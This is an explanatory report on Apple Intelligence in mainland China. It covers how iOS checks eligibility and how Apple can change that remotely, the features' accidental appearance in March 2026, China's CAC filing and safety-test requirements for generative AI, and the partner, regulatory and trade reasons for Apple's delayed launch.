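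Finally, the phone saves the answer, along with the result of each check, so that other software can look it up. The article reproduces the saved record from a phone on which Apple Intelligence was working. The record lists six checks: the region code, the phone's language, Siri's language, whether the device could run generative models, whether the system had started from an external drive and whether the device was a shared iPad. It does not list location or account country, although Apple's current rules for China use both. Apple has therefore either extended the Greymatter rule since 2024 or checks location and account country somewhere else.

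### What Apple can change from its servers

In September 2024 the Greymatter rule was part of the iOS code. It required a region code other than CH, Siri set to US English, and the phone set to any English except the Indian or Singaporean variety. To change a rule like this, Apple has to release a new version of iOS, and each owner has to install it.

Other rules were in a configuration file that phones download separately. Apple can edit this file at any time, and active phones download the new version automatically, although it may take a few days to reach all of them. The article's author presumed that Apple uses the file to make quick changes easier.

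It isn't clear which of the two methods controlled the China block in March 2026. Apple had loosened the language conditions by then, but it added languages in iOS updates such as 18.4, so it could have made those changes in the code.

A developer's question on Apple's forum, *Brazil Digital ECA Eligibility after the 26.4 Release*, suggests that Apple may have been changing regional eligibility remotely that same month. A law requiring age checks had just taken effect in Brazil, and apps can check through iOS whether it applies to a user. The developer found that on some phones the result was yes as late as 23 March and later no, with the same iOS build and account settings. The developer suspected a change on Apple's servers. That would explain the different results, but Apple has not confirmed it, and the age check may not use the same system as Apple Intelligence.

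Apple can also control the feature remotely through the on-device models, which even a phone that passes every check must download from Apple. heise's *Apple fixes Apple Intelligence problem with iPhone 17* describes a fault in which new iPhones lost Apple Intelligence after a few days and prompted their owners to download the model again, but the download stalled partway through. Apple apparently fixed this from its side, without an iOS update, though it took several days. Apple also runs the Private Cloud Compute servers, so it could presumably refuse requests from a particular group of phones.

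The Chinese version seems to add another downloadable part, a security component from an unnamed local company. TechNode's *iOS 27 Beta Code Points to China-Specific Apple Intelligence Setup* (2026) reported in August that a test version of iOS 27 referred to this component, which the phone would download and update automatically.

### The same iPhone from Shanghai and from Singapore

Suppose Apple sells one iPhone 16 in Shanghai and another in Singapore. The phones have the same chip and version of iOS, and both owners have set their phone and Siri to Simplified Chinese. Both phones meet the hardware and language requirements for Apple Intelligence.

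The Shanghai phone is ineligible for Apple Intelligence because Apple sold it in China. Apple makes no exception for owners who live or travel elsewhere. One 9to5Mac reader bought an iPhone while visiting China and still had no Apple Intelligence after leaving the country. Macs and iPads from China appeared to have the same problem, according to heise's *Apple devices from China*.

Apple Intelligence is unavailable on an iPhone bought in Singapore only if the phone is in mainland China and its owner's Apple account is also registered there. Under Apple's current wording, both conditions must be met, although heise described them as separate obstacles. A Singaporean whose account is registered at home can therefore keep using the features on a business trip to Shanghai.

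| Phone bought in | Account registered in | Phone is now in | Apple Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | Mainland China | Shanghai | Blocked |
| Shanghai | Singapore | Singapore | Blocked |
| Singapore | Singapore | Singapore | Works |
| Singapore | Singapore | Shanghai | Works |
| Singapore | Mainland China | Singapore | Works |
| Singapore | Mainland China | Shanghai | Blocked |

The March release reversed the result in the first row. The phones in the reports were mainland devices in mainland China, so the region code check must have failed, or Apple must have changed or bypassed it.

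These rules will change when Apple launches the Chinese version. Apple says people who already own a suitable device will then be able to activate "a core set" of features in the mainland. It does not say what a phone bought in Shanghai will be able to do in Singapore. In 2025, heise guessed that Apple would keep the foreign version blocked on Chinese hardware.

### What could have gone wrong in March?

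Apple has not disclosed the cause. In its fullest statement, to Ma, it said the fault allowed access to models from other regions, but not which part of the system failed. Three kinds of fault are plausible, and each would have left different signs.

| Possible fault | When the features would appear | Which devices would get them | How they would disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error in the rule file | When the phone downloads the file | Any whose software takes the rule from the file | Gradually, as phones download the corrected file |
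| An error in the code of iOS 26.4 | On installing iOS 26.4, from 24 March | Only those with iOS 26.4 or later | With the next update, unless Apple blocks the features remotely |
| A launch configuration published too early | When Apple publishes it | Those that Apple had chosen for the Chinese launch | When Apple withdraws it |

iOS 26.4 had already been out for a week when the features appeared, so an error in that version cannot explain the timing by itself. The features also disappeared within hours, faster than Apple could have released a new version and got people to install it.

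A fault that arrives with an update usually persists after the phone is restarted or reset. One example comes from Hong Kong, where Apple does not block the features. In *Apple Intelligence & Siri menu missing on Hong Kong iPhone 16e*, a user reports that the menu disappeared after they installed the first iOS 27 beta and did not return after several restarts and resets.

Apple therefore most likely triggered the March release with a change on its servers, though phones may also have needed iOS 26.4. For example, if Apple had moved the China rule from the code to the file in that version, a mistake in the file would have affected only phones with iOS 26.4 or later. This would fit the reports, but nobody has shown that Apple moved the rule.

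A server change could also explain why CnTechPost and the leaker in AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence finally rolls out in China* (2026) linked the features to an update. An update restarts the phone and may prompt it to download new files and repeat its eligibility checks. If so, a phone that had just updated would have shown the new menu sooner than others, even if the update didn't cause the fault.

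An error in the rule file would explain why only some users saw the features, since a file that was online for a few hours would have reached only the phones that checked for it during that time. The quick withdrawal is harder to explain. A phone with the faulty file should have kept it until its next check, and any models it had already downloaded could have kept working. But City News Service reported that even people who had downloaded the models lost access. Either their phones checked again soon afterwards, or Apple had a faster way to disable the features. Users do not seem to have had a grace period like the one in the payments rule.

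A launch configuration is a set of instructions that Apple prepares in advance and publishes on launch day. It would have to open the feature to mainland phones and direct them to the Chinese models and services. This explanation fits Gurman's remark in MacTech that the product had long been ready. It would also explain why Apple removed documentation along with the menu, as heise online reported. Users probably received the foreign version, which counts against this explanation unless Apple published only the part that opened the feature. In that case, the phones would have downloaded the same models as phones elsewhere.

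A premature launch configuration is plausible because people are more likely to make a mistake in a setting they are working on, and Apple's staff had little reason to touch the China setting except to prepare for the launch. But Apple did not activate the approved version on existing software. MacRumors' *iOS 27.3 Beta Brings Apple Intelligence to China* (2026) reports that developers in China had to install that beta before they could turn the features on. If the Chinese version needed new code in November, a configuration for iOS 26.4 would have been of little use in March, except as a test. The evidence does not clearly favour either explanation.

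Reports from people using mainland iPhones abroad could help show which change Apple made. There are many such people, and it was early evening in London when the features appeared in China, so owners there could have noticed. They should have received the features if Apple had accidentally dropped the region code check everywhere, but not if Apple had opened them only to phones located in the mainland, as a launch configuration might. The news coverage mentions no cases abroad, which slightly favours a change specific to the mainland, but the reporters were looking at posts from people in China. A copy of the rule file from that night, or the saved eligibility record of an affected phone, would be much stronger evidence.

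## What approval does a generative AI service need in China?

A company offering generative AI to the public in mainland China normally has to complete two filings. One adds its algorithm to an online register. The other covers the whole service and is complete only after a provincial regulator and then the CAC have reviewed the company's documents and tested its model. A product that only passes requests to a model already on the CAC's list can go through a simpler registration.

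### Which services the rules cover

The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to any service that uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or similar content to the public in China. It makes no exception for foreign companies or particular kinds of device.

The rules do not cover Hong Kong or Macao because the Chinese term for "inside the borders" (*jingnei*) means only the mainland. This definition comes from a translator's note in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the national test standard from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

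Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. The law firm Han Kun explains in *平衡与发展* (2023) that this exemption was not in the first draft and reassured companies that wanted to use AI internally. Under this rule, Apple's staff in Shanghai could test an unfiled model internally, but Apple could not offer it to customers.

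The rules apply even if a company keeps its servers abroad. Under Article 20, if a service that reaches the mainland from outside does not comply, the CAC must notify the relevant organisations so that they take technical or other measures against it.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", in the translation by the Library of Congress (2023). Roughly, this means services that could influence what many people think or move them to act together. The Interim Measures do not define either phrase, which leaves the regulator a lot of discretion. A tool that writes text for millions of phone owners might mobilise people, but a tool that removes strangers from photos is very unlikely to.

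The stricter April 2023 draft required every provider to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The Library of Congress describes the final Article 17 as also requiring an application to the CAC, but the Chinese text only requires providers to "carry out" an assessment under the relevant state rules. In practice, the company assesses itself first, and regulators then review the assessment.

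### How the two filings differ

The algorithm filing requirement predates the Interim Measures and comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Those rules cover algorithms that generate content as well as those that rank search results or select videos. In January 2023, the requirement was extended by rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, sound and images. Under the deep synthesis rules, both the company that offers a service and the company that supplies its technology must file if the service could influence public opinion (Han Kun, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, 2026). A phone maker and its model supplier may therefore each need an algorithm filing for the same feature.

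The older rules affected foreign models before the Interim Measures took effect. On 31 July 2023, a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Han Kun's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023) quotes the operator, which cited the deep synthesis rules and said the apps lacked the licences needed to operate in China.

The Guangzhou city government explains the procedures in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. For the algorithm filing, a company first registers in the CAC's online system and then describes the algorithm. It submits a letter of commitment, an account of who is responsible for the algorithm's safety, a self-assessment, and a summary for publication. The 2022 rules require the filing within ten working days after the service starts.

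The service filing, which the guide calls "large-model filing", is more thorough because regulators test the model's output. The Interim Measures do not describe it as a separate procedure. Article 17 mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing, from which the CAC has developed the service filing.

Article 17 also doesn't specify when a company must file. It leaves the details of the assessment to other state rules, and the algorithm rules it refers to let companies file up to ten working days after launch. But regulators expect companies to complete the service filing before launch. The main form is called a "go-live filing form", and companies must supply test accounts so that officials can try the product. Apple also treated the filing as a condition for release when it said in March that the launch timing depended on regulatory approval.

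In Chinese administrative law, a filing is in principle a notification, whereas a licence is a permission. Article 23 of the Interim Measures mentions licences separately, which suggests that its drafters did not consider the filing a licence. Liu Tianlong (2025) writes in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* that even the legal nature of the simpler algorithm filing is disputed, and also criticises its unclear scope and weak public disclosure. In practice, the generative AI filing works much like a licence, because a company can fail a test and have to try again.

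| | Algorithm filing | Service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | An algorithm and its uses | A generative AI service and its model | A product that calls a model already on file |
| Who handles it | The CAC's online system | A provincial office, then the CAC | The local office |
| Safety evidence | Self-assessment of the algorithm | Full safety assessment report and tests of the model | Test materials, but no safety assessment report |
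| Result | Algorithm filing number | Service filing number | Go-live number |

### From application to publication

A company first contacts its provincial internet regulator, which gives it the filing form. The company then assesses its own service and assembles the documents. According to the Guangzhou guide, these include the safety assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for the people who label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company must also describe its training data, how the model works and how it reviews content.

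Officials need two kinds of test account, one with the company's additional content filters and one without. Comparing them shows how much of the product's good behaviour comes from the model and how much from the filters.

The provincial office checks the documents and runs its own safety tests. If it finds problems, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits them again. When the office is satisfied, it sends the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents and the technology again. An application that passes gets a filing number. If it fails, the company has to go through the process again.

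The CAC then adds the service to its public list. Once the service is running, the company must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's information page, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). If Apple had displayed this notice in March, users would not have needed to ask the assistant which model it was using.

Neither the Interim Measures nor the Guangzhou guide sets a time limit for the review. The CAC's notices show when services completed the process but not when their makers applied, so they give no average duration. Apple's case took at least 14 weeks, from 31 March, when the company said it was taking part in the process, to its filing in early July. This may not be typical, because Apple was in the first group of phone services to complete the process and had probably applied before 31 March.

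The CAC can take weeks to publish a completed filing. On 20 November, it published the names of services that had completed their filings in September and October, so a service that finished on 1 September would have been listed more than 11 weeks later. But the CAC does not always wait for the regular list, and it announced Apple's filing after a week.

| Date | Services filed | Products registered |
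|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, those for 2025 from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and those for August 2026 from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The latest figures, from the CAC itself, show that 497 services completed a filing in the first ten months of 2026, more than the 446 in all of 2025.

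The process is therefore routine for many companies. But the CAC's totals don't measure how difficult it is, because they exclude failed applications and companies that gave up.

### The test in numbers

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for the safety of generative AI services, sets the numerical requirements for the test. It took effect on 1 November 2025, five months before the March release. The "T" means the standard is recommended rather than compulsory, but its introduction states that it supports the management of filings, so a company that ignored it would take a considerable risk.

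The standard lists 31 safety risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating "core socialist values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography, harmful false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Harming health, reputation or privacy |
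| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance |

To test for these risks, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language and type of content the service offers. Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums add up to 1,130, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The company has to update the bank at least once a month.

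The company draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, and people check the model's answers. It also draws at least 1,000 for a software check, which can use keywords or a model trained to recognise forbidden content. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

The 90% pass rate, which sounds low for content that Chinese law forbids, applies to the model alone, because the standard defines generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing. The company also has to screen what users type, and its filters can stop some of the bad answers that the model would otherwise give. On this reading, a company could not make an unsuitable model pass just by adding a strict filter.

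A model could pass the content test by refusing to answer anything, since a refusal is unlikely to contain a forbidden statement. The standard therefore uses two more question banks, each with at least 500 questions. One contains requests the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, including ones about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, and about gender, age, occupation and health.

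Testers draw at least 300 questions from each of these banks. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. Both percentages appear in an appendix of reference methods. The main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal or harmful content, and answer the rest.

A company also may not train on a source, such as a website, supplier or public dataset, if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. After filtering, people check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software also checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must be acceptable.

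### One model that passes and one that fails

Suppose two companies test their models with the smallest samples the standard allows. Model A makes more mistakes than model B, but model B is so cautious that it also refuses to answer ordinary questions.

| Test | Requirement | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers checked by people | At least 900 of 1,000 acceptable | 960 | 985 |
| Answers checked by software | At least 900 of 1,000 acceptable | 935 | 970 |
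| Requests it should refuse | At least 285 of 300 refused | 288 | 299 |
| Questions it should answer | At most 15 of 300 refused | 9 | 36 |
| Result | All four | Passes | Fails |

Model B gives fewer forbidden answers and refuses almost every dangerous request, but it also refuses 12% of the questions it should answer, which might include a schoolchild's question about a historical figure. The developer could retrain it to answer more of these questions, but would then have to test it again, because the retrained model may also answer some requests that it had correctly refused.

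A model developed for Singapore might fail in the opposite way. Without training on what Chinese law treats as harmful to the national image, it might answer some of the 300 requests it should refuse, and it would fail if it answered 16 or more.

Chance also affects the result with samples this small. A model that refuses exactly 95% of such requests in the long run will usually score between 92.5% and 97.5% on 300 questions and will fail nearly half the time, so a sensible company would aim well above the limit.

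The scores also depend on who writes the questions. Under the standard, companies build their own question banks, so a company could fill its bank with questions that its model answers well. The provincial office's separate tests reduce this problem, but the Guangzhou guide doesn't specify which questions officials use.

### When is registration enough?

A company doesn't need to repeat all these tests if its product only uses someone else's model. For example, a phone might have a button that sends the user's question to a Chinese chatbot company and shows the reply. If the chatbot company has already filed its model, the phone maker can register the button with the local office. The phone maker still submits test accounts and other documents, but not a safety assessment report.

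The Cyberspace Administration of China describes registration as a procedure for products that directly call a filed model, through a programming interface or by other means. Neither that description nor the Interim Measures limits registration to Chinese companies, so a foreign device maker can probably use the procedure.

The foreign company must still use a filed model, so it cannot simply connect the phone to ChatGPT. Article 23 of the Interim Measures also requires it to comply with China's foreign investment laws, and it may need a Chinese company to operate the service. In *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide for foreign companies, Sabio (2026) warns that the full filing can affect the choice of operator, where the service runs and how the model is built. The guide's publisher, AppInChina, sells services to companies entering the Chinese market, so it has an interest in making the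 process sound demanding.

Registration would not have been enough for the version of Apple Intelligence sold abroad, because its writing tools and summaries rely on Apple's own models. Apple had to either replace these with models already on file or file its own service. It chose to file, and so did Samsung. MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026) reports that both completed the process in July alongside Chinese phone makers, which shows that the full filing is open to foreign device makers.

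### How do the rules apply to a model on a phone?

Much of the Interim Measures is written for services that a company can monitor and control while people use them. Article 14, for example, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model through further training or other measures, and report to the authorities. A chatbot company can do this on its own servers. A phone maker normally can't see what an on-device model generates, and the model keeps working when the phone is offline.

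Article 2 covers the provision of generated content to the public and does not mention where the computing takes place, though such a model could arguably be seen as just software that the customer has bought, like a spell checker. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) settled the question in practice in July 2026, when its *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) announced that seven phone services had completed filings under the Interim Measures. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the CAC had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones. Three more phone services followed in September and October.

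The 2025 standard already had a section for on-device models. Users must activate the service through an official channel on first use. The phone needs a security module that checks the model's output, for example against a list of keywords, and keeps safety logs. When the phone is online, it must receive new keywords and security settings. The company must also be able to repair flaws in the model and repeatedly remind users who have gone a long time without a major update.

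These rules move part of the monitoring from the company's servers to the customer's phone. The module can block answers to requests for forbidden text while the phone is offline, but it will not recognise newly forbidden phrases until the phone reconnects.

The self-updating security component that TechNode found in iOS 27's code closely matches this description. The reports from March mention no such module, but users would not necessarily have noticed one.

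The logs could conflict with Apple's promise to keep requests on the phone private. But under the standard, the phone can either upload the logs when it is online or let someone export them from the device. The standard also doesn't specify whether the logs must include the user's text. Apple could therefore comply without automatically sending anyone a copy of each conversation.

Private Cloud Compute may be harder to adapt. The standard requires providers of all services to screen what users type and to set a rule for suspending users who enter illegal or harmful content repeatedly or a certain number of times in a day. The provider must therefore count each user's violations across requests. Apple designed its one-time tokens to prevent its servers from linking requests from the same person. It could perhaps keep the count on the phone, where the user is already identified.

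### Does the system protect users or censor them?

The Interim Measures present the system as a way to support AI while limiting its harms. The aims listed in Article 1 include the healthy development of the technology, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and companies. Article 3 provides for "inclusive and prudent" supervision that varies with the type of service and its risks. Article 4 sets duties that include preventing discrimination, respecting privacy and copyright, and making answers more accurate.

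The same article requires services to uphold "core socialist values", the Communist Party's official set of national and personal values. It forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred.

Jia Kai, a scholar of public administration at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, defends the assessment system in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*. He was writing about the 2024 technical document that preceded the national standard. He considers the document an important start, though it was not compulsory, because it was the first from a national body in China to set out what an AI safety assessment should examine. He adds that other countries are adopting such assessments. Jia later helped draft the 2025 standard, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

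CSET's translators are more critical. Their introduction to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, a 2024 version of the standard, says the standard addresses some cybersecurity concerns but "primarily focuses" on preventing content that the Party finds objectionable. Their examples include criticism of the Party's monopoly on power, as well as hate speech and copyright infringement, which many governments also restrict. They note in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* that the related rules for training data define safety to include censoring unflattering content about China.

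The numbers in the final standard partly support this criticism. Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political: inciting subversion, harming national security or the country's image, and inciting separatism. At the minimum sizes, they account for 150 of the 2,000 questions in the content test. A model that gave forbidden answers to all 150 but made no other mistakes would still score 92.5%.

The refusal test is much stricter. Again at the minimum sizes, at least 60 of the 500 requests that a model should refuse are political. A model that answered all of these could refuse at most 88% of the 500, well below the required 95%. Most of the standard concerns other risks, but a model that freely helps users attack the political system will almost certainly fail.

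To pass, a model must also answer ordinary questions about China's political system and history, and its answers must not harm the national image. A supporter could point out that this stops companies from blocking whole subjects. A critic could call it a deeper form of censorship, because companies have to train the model to give an acceptable account of these subjects instead of declining to answer.

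The legal texts alone cannot support either view. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, the pseudonymous Bit Wise complains that the debate over whether China is putting AI "in chains" or giving it a "helping hand" has paid too little attention to how officials apply the rules. CSET doubts whether China can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard when its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

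### Does it favour Chinese models?

Neither the Interim Measures nor the 2025 standard requires a company to use a Chinese model. Article 6 of the Measures encourages China's own development of algorithms and chips, but also international cooperation. The 2024 document included a supply chain security assessment of the hardware behind a model, as CSET noted. That assessment could have favoured Chinese suppliers, but the 2025 standard does not include it.

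The rules still make things easier for Chinese developers. Companies that use data from abroad have to combine it with domestic data in "reasonable" proportions, which the standard doesn't define. They also need records showing that they sampled each source, before and after collecting the data, for content that is illegal or harmful by Chinese standards. An American company that has already trained a model on web data from around the world is unlikely to have these records. Training a new model for China or using a Chinese partner's might be easier.

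The simpler registration route has a similar effect, because it is available only for models already on file. Chinese companies also helped to write the test. The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include Baidu, Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud companies, DeepSeek and the phone maker OPPO, but no foreign company.

The filings by Apple and Samsung are good evidence that the system does not shut out foreign brands, but weaker evidence that it accepts foreign models. Apple reportedly trained a separate model for China with Alibaba's help, and KrASIA's *ModelBest's on-device AI model is coming to Samsung smartphones* reports that Samsung will use a model from ModelBest, a Beijing company that also helped draft the standard. A clearer test would be a filing for a model that a foreign company trained for the rest of the world and then adapted for China.

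## Why was Apple still without approval in March 2026, and did the wait hurt its sales?

Apple took eight months after announcing Apple Intelligence to choose a Chinese partner, and then waited more than a year for clearance from the CAC. Neither Apple nor the regulator has publicly explained why clearance took so long. Apple's sales in the region grew strongly in the last months before the March release, so the missing features did not cause a slump then, although Apple might have sold more phones with them.

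### The search for a partner

In November 2024 a senior CAC official told the *Financial Times* that foreign companies faced a "difficult and long process" to offer their own models in China, but that foreign device makers using Chinese models the regulator had already vetted could expect a "simple and straightforward" one. 9to5Mac's *China tries to exert control over Apple Intelligence launch there* quotes the interview and adds that, according to two of the newspaper's sources, Apple had considered using its own models in China while also talking to Chinese companies. A JP Morgan analyst expected Apple to be flexible, but thought the launch would slip to the second half of 2025.

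Baidu was an obvious candidate, since Apple already used its search engine in China. But in December 2024 the news site The Information, citing two people familiar with the project, reported that the work was going badly. According to MacRumors' summary of the report, *Apple Struggling to Adapt Apple Intelligence for China* (2024), Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 had trouble understanding prompts and answering common requests accurately. The companies also disagreed about what a good answer was. Baidu wanted to rely on what the model had learned in training, while Apple wanted answers that reflected how each person used their iPhone.

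Apple and Baidu also clashed over privacy, because Baidu wanted to save and analyse data from iPhone users, which Apple's privacy commitments forbid. According to heise online's *Apple Intelligence in China*, this was a bigger problem than with ChatGPT because ERNIE was supposed to run on the phone as well as in the cloud. In other countries, Apple lets only its own models work that deep in the operating system, where they summarise people's messages and emails. Apple was nevertheless paying Baidu a fee and had agreed to cover its computing costs, whereas Apple and OpenAI reportedly paid each other nothing.

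According to media reports cited by China Daily (2025), Apple also considered the Chinese start-up DeepSeek, but decided that it had too few staff and too little experience to support so many customers. Apple chose Alibaba instead, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed the deal at a conference in Dubai on 13 February 2025. SpaceDaily's *Alibaba to supply AI tech for Apple's iPhones in China* (2025) quotes him saying that Apple had to work with Chinese AI companies "because of regulatory issues and things like that".

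Global Times, citing The Information, reported that Alibaba appealed to Apple partly because of its vast store of personal data. That would fit Apple's wish for more personal answers, but it is hard to reconcile with the privacy dispute that had troubled the Baidu project. Baidu stayed on in a smaller role beside Alibaba, according to reports that February.

### Three signs of a launch that did not come

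Apple applied to the Chinese regulators in early 2025. During the rest of the year, the press repeatedly expected a launch.

In June, Alibaba released open-source versions of its Qwen3 models for MLX, Apple's framework for running AI models on its devices. Alibaba could publish these for developers whether or not the CAC had cleared Apple's product, but the *South China Morning Post* thought the release could signal a launch. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence could be about to launch in China* added that fears that the tariff war would delay it seemed to have been resolved.

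In September, Bloomberg reported that Apple expected to launch by the end of the year, according to TechNode (2025). Tim Cook was more cautious at a finance conference in Shanghai on 18 October. He gave no date but said Apple was "working on getting [Apple Intelligence] into China right now", according to Tech Newsday's *Cook says Apple working to bring AI to China* (2025).

A feedback form for Chinese users then appeared on Apple's website late in the year, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China*. Apple probably wouldn't have made the form without a product to ask about, but a company can prepare one long before a regulator decides.

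### Were the technical and content requirements the problem?

These requirements explain the delay up to February 2025 fairly well. Apple could not bring its foreign product to China unchanged, and its first attempt to adapt a Chinese model ran into trouble. The evidence comes from two anonymous people, but their account is specific and consistent with Apple's later choice of Alibaba as its main partner.

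It is less clear why Apple was still waiting 13 months after Tsai's announcement, since it had done roughly what the CAC official recommended. One possible reason is that its product did not qualify for the simple process. In June 2025, 9to5Mac described the plan as a system on the phone that would check and modify the output of Apple's own models to meet the government's requirements. Officials could request changes through Alibaba. If Apple still used its own models, it needed a full filing.

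On-device models were also new to the regulator, which had no national standard for them until November 2025 and cleared none for phones until July 2026. Apple therefore probably applied before the CAC had a settled way to test them. Chinese phone makers did offer AI features in the meantime, but they may have relied on server-based models that were already on file.

This would explain the wait without any political motive, but it is an inference, because no official has given it as the reason. Gurman's remark that the product had long been ready is consistent with it, since Apple could have finished its own work while the regulator was still testing or asking for changes.

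### Did the trade conflict hold it up?

The *Financial Times* reported in early June 2025 that the applications Apple and Alibaba had submitted that year for several jointly developed products had stalled at the CAC. Two people familiar with the matter blamed "increasing geopolitical uncertainties between China and the US", according to the passage quoted in Christoffel's *China is forcing Apple Intelligence delays as trade war leverage*. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters' request for comment, and Reuters could not reach the CAC, according to its story in The Standard.

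The headline about "leverage" goes further than this passage. An official who is nervous about approving an American product during a trade dispute might delay the application without anyone planning to use it as leverage. The two sources are decent evidence that the applications were stalled in mid-2025, but weaker evidence of why, because a regulator does not have to tell applicants its motives and the sources may have been guessing.

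In October 2025, Chinese regulators allowed Apple to release the iPhone Air after a delay of about a month. Cook had just met a Chinese minister and promised to invest more in the country, as Semafor's *Apple pledges to boost China investment* (2025) reported. The approval came while trade tensions were high, so those tensions did not block every Apple product. But Beijing could have approved the phone and still held back Apple Intelligence as leverage.

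Apple was still under pressure from Beijing in March 2026. After it lowered the fees it charges Chinese app developers, the Communist Party's newspaper *People's Daily* called for more concessions and an end to "monopolistic" practices, according to Fortune's *Apple CEO praises China partners as Beijing applies pressure* (2026), a Bloomberg story published nine days before the accidental release. None of this concerned AI, but it shows that Apple had several disputes to settle with Beijing at once.

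In July, the CAC cleared Apple together with Samsung and Chinese phone makers, which is the best evidence that it had not been blocking Apple in particular. A trade dispute with the United States would not explain why the Chinese companies had no earlier clearance for such models, unless they had applied much later than Apple.

### Did Washington stand in the way?

American objections to the Alibaba deal are the best documented of the political obstacles. *The New York Times* reported them in May 2025 (reproduced in ABS News Service's *Apple Turns to Alibaba China for AI*, 2025). Three people familiar with the discussions said that officials from the White House and the House Select Committee on China had asked Apple's executives about the deal's terms, what data Apple would share with Alibaba and whether Apple would make legal commitments to Chinese regulators. Two of the people said the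 executives could not answer most of these questions at a meeting with the committee in March 2025.

The officials feared that Alibaba would use the deal to improve its AI and that the Chinese military would eventually benefit. They also worried about spreading chatbots that operate under Chinese censorship. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat from Illinois, called Apple's lack of openness "extremely disturbing" and accused Alibaba of close ties to the military. He was concerned about the rights of Apple's Chinese users. (9to5Mac's summary instead mentions data from American citizens, which does not match his statement.)

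Washington had stopped an Apple deal before, in 2022, when it pressed the company to drop a plan to buy memory chips from the Chinese manufacturer YMTC. Investors took the new objections seriously, and Alibaba's shares fell by as much as 4.8% in Hong Kong after the report (Yang, 2025, *Alibaba shares slide as AI deal with Apple faces U.S. scrutiny*).

But these objections may not have delayed the deal. The Trump administration discussed putting Alibaba on a list of companies that American firms may not do business with, but the reports do not show that this stopped Apple. A few weeks later the *Financial Times* described the joint applications as pending in Beijing, so Apple had not withdrawn them, and Alibaba was still its partner. The objections could have made Apple more hesitant to accept conditions from the CAC, since the committee specifically feared such commitments, but no source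 reports that they did.

The most likely main cause of the delay after February 2025 seems to be the difficulty of getting a new kind of product through China's approval process. The trade conflict may well have slowed approval further. Washington's objections probably affected the timing least, although they are the only one of the three factors that politicians raised under their own names.

### The case that the wait cost Apple sales

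Many reports treated the missing features as a commercial problem. The Next Web wrote that Huawei had narrowly overtaken Apple in Chinese smartphone shipments in 2025 and took this as a sign that the lack of Apple Intelligence had put Apple at a disadvantage. It did not name the source of the shipment data.

Apple's rivals had more AI to advertise. Huawei built DeepSeek's models into its devices and cloud services. Oppo added DeepSeek to its phones and promised to bring generative AI to 100 million users. (The Next Web calls DeepSeek Alibaba's model, but DeepSeek is a separate company.) Gordon (2026) reported in *John Ternus, Apple’s new CEO, inherits a rebounding China business* that in December 2025 ZTE showed a prototype that used an assistant from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to open apps by voice command.

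In January 2025 Cook told investors that results had been better in markets where Apple Intelligence was available, according to Fortune (2025), which is some evidence that the wait hurt sales in China. But the features had been out for only about two months by the end of 2024, and China differed from those markets in other ways. For instance, Apple faced a resurgent Huawei there, and Beijing had ordered government departments and state companies to stop using iPhones at work.

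Richard Kramer, an analyst at Arete Research, told *The New York Times* that without Alibaba, iPhone owners in China could still download AI apps, though this would be less convenient than what rivals might offer. He expected people to keep buying iPhones, but thought they would be harder to sell.

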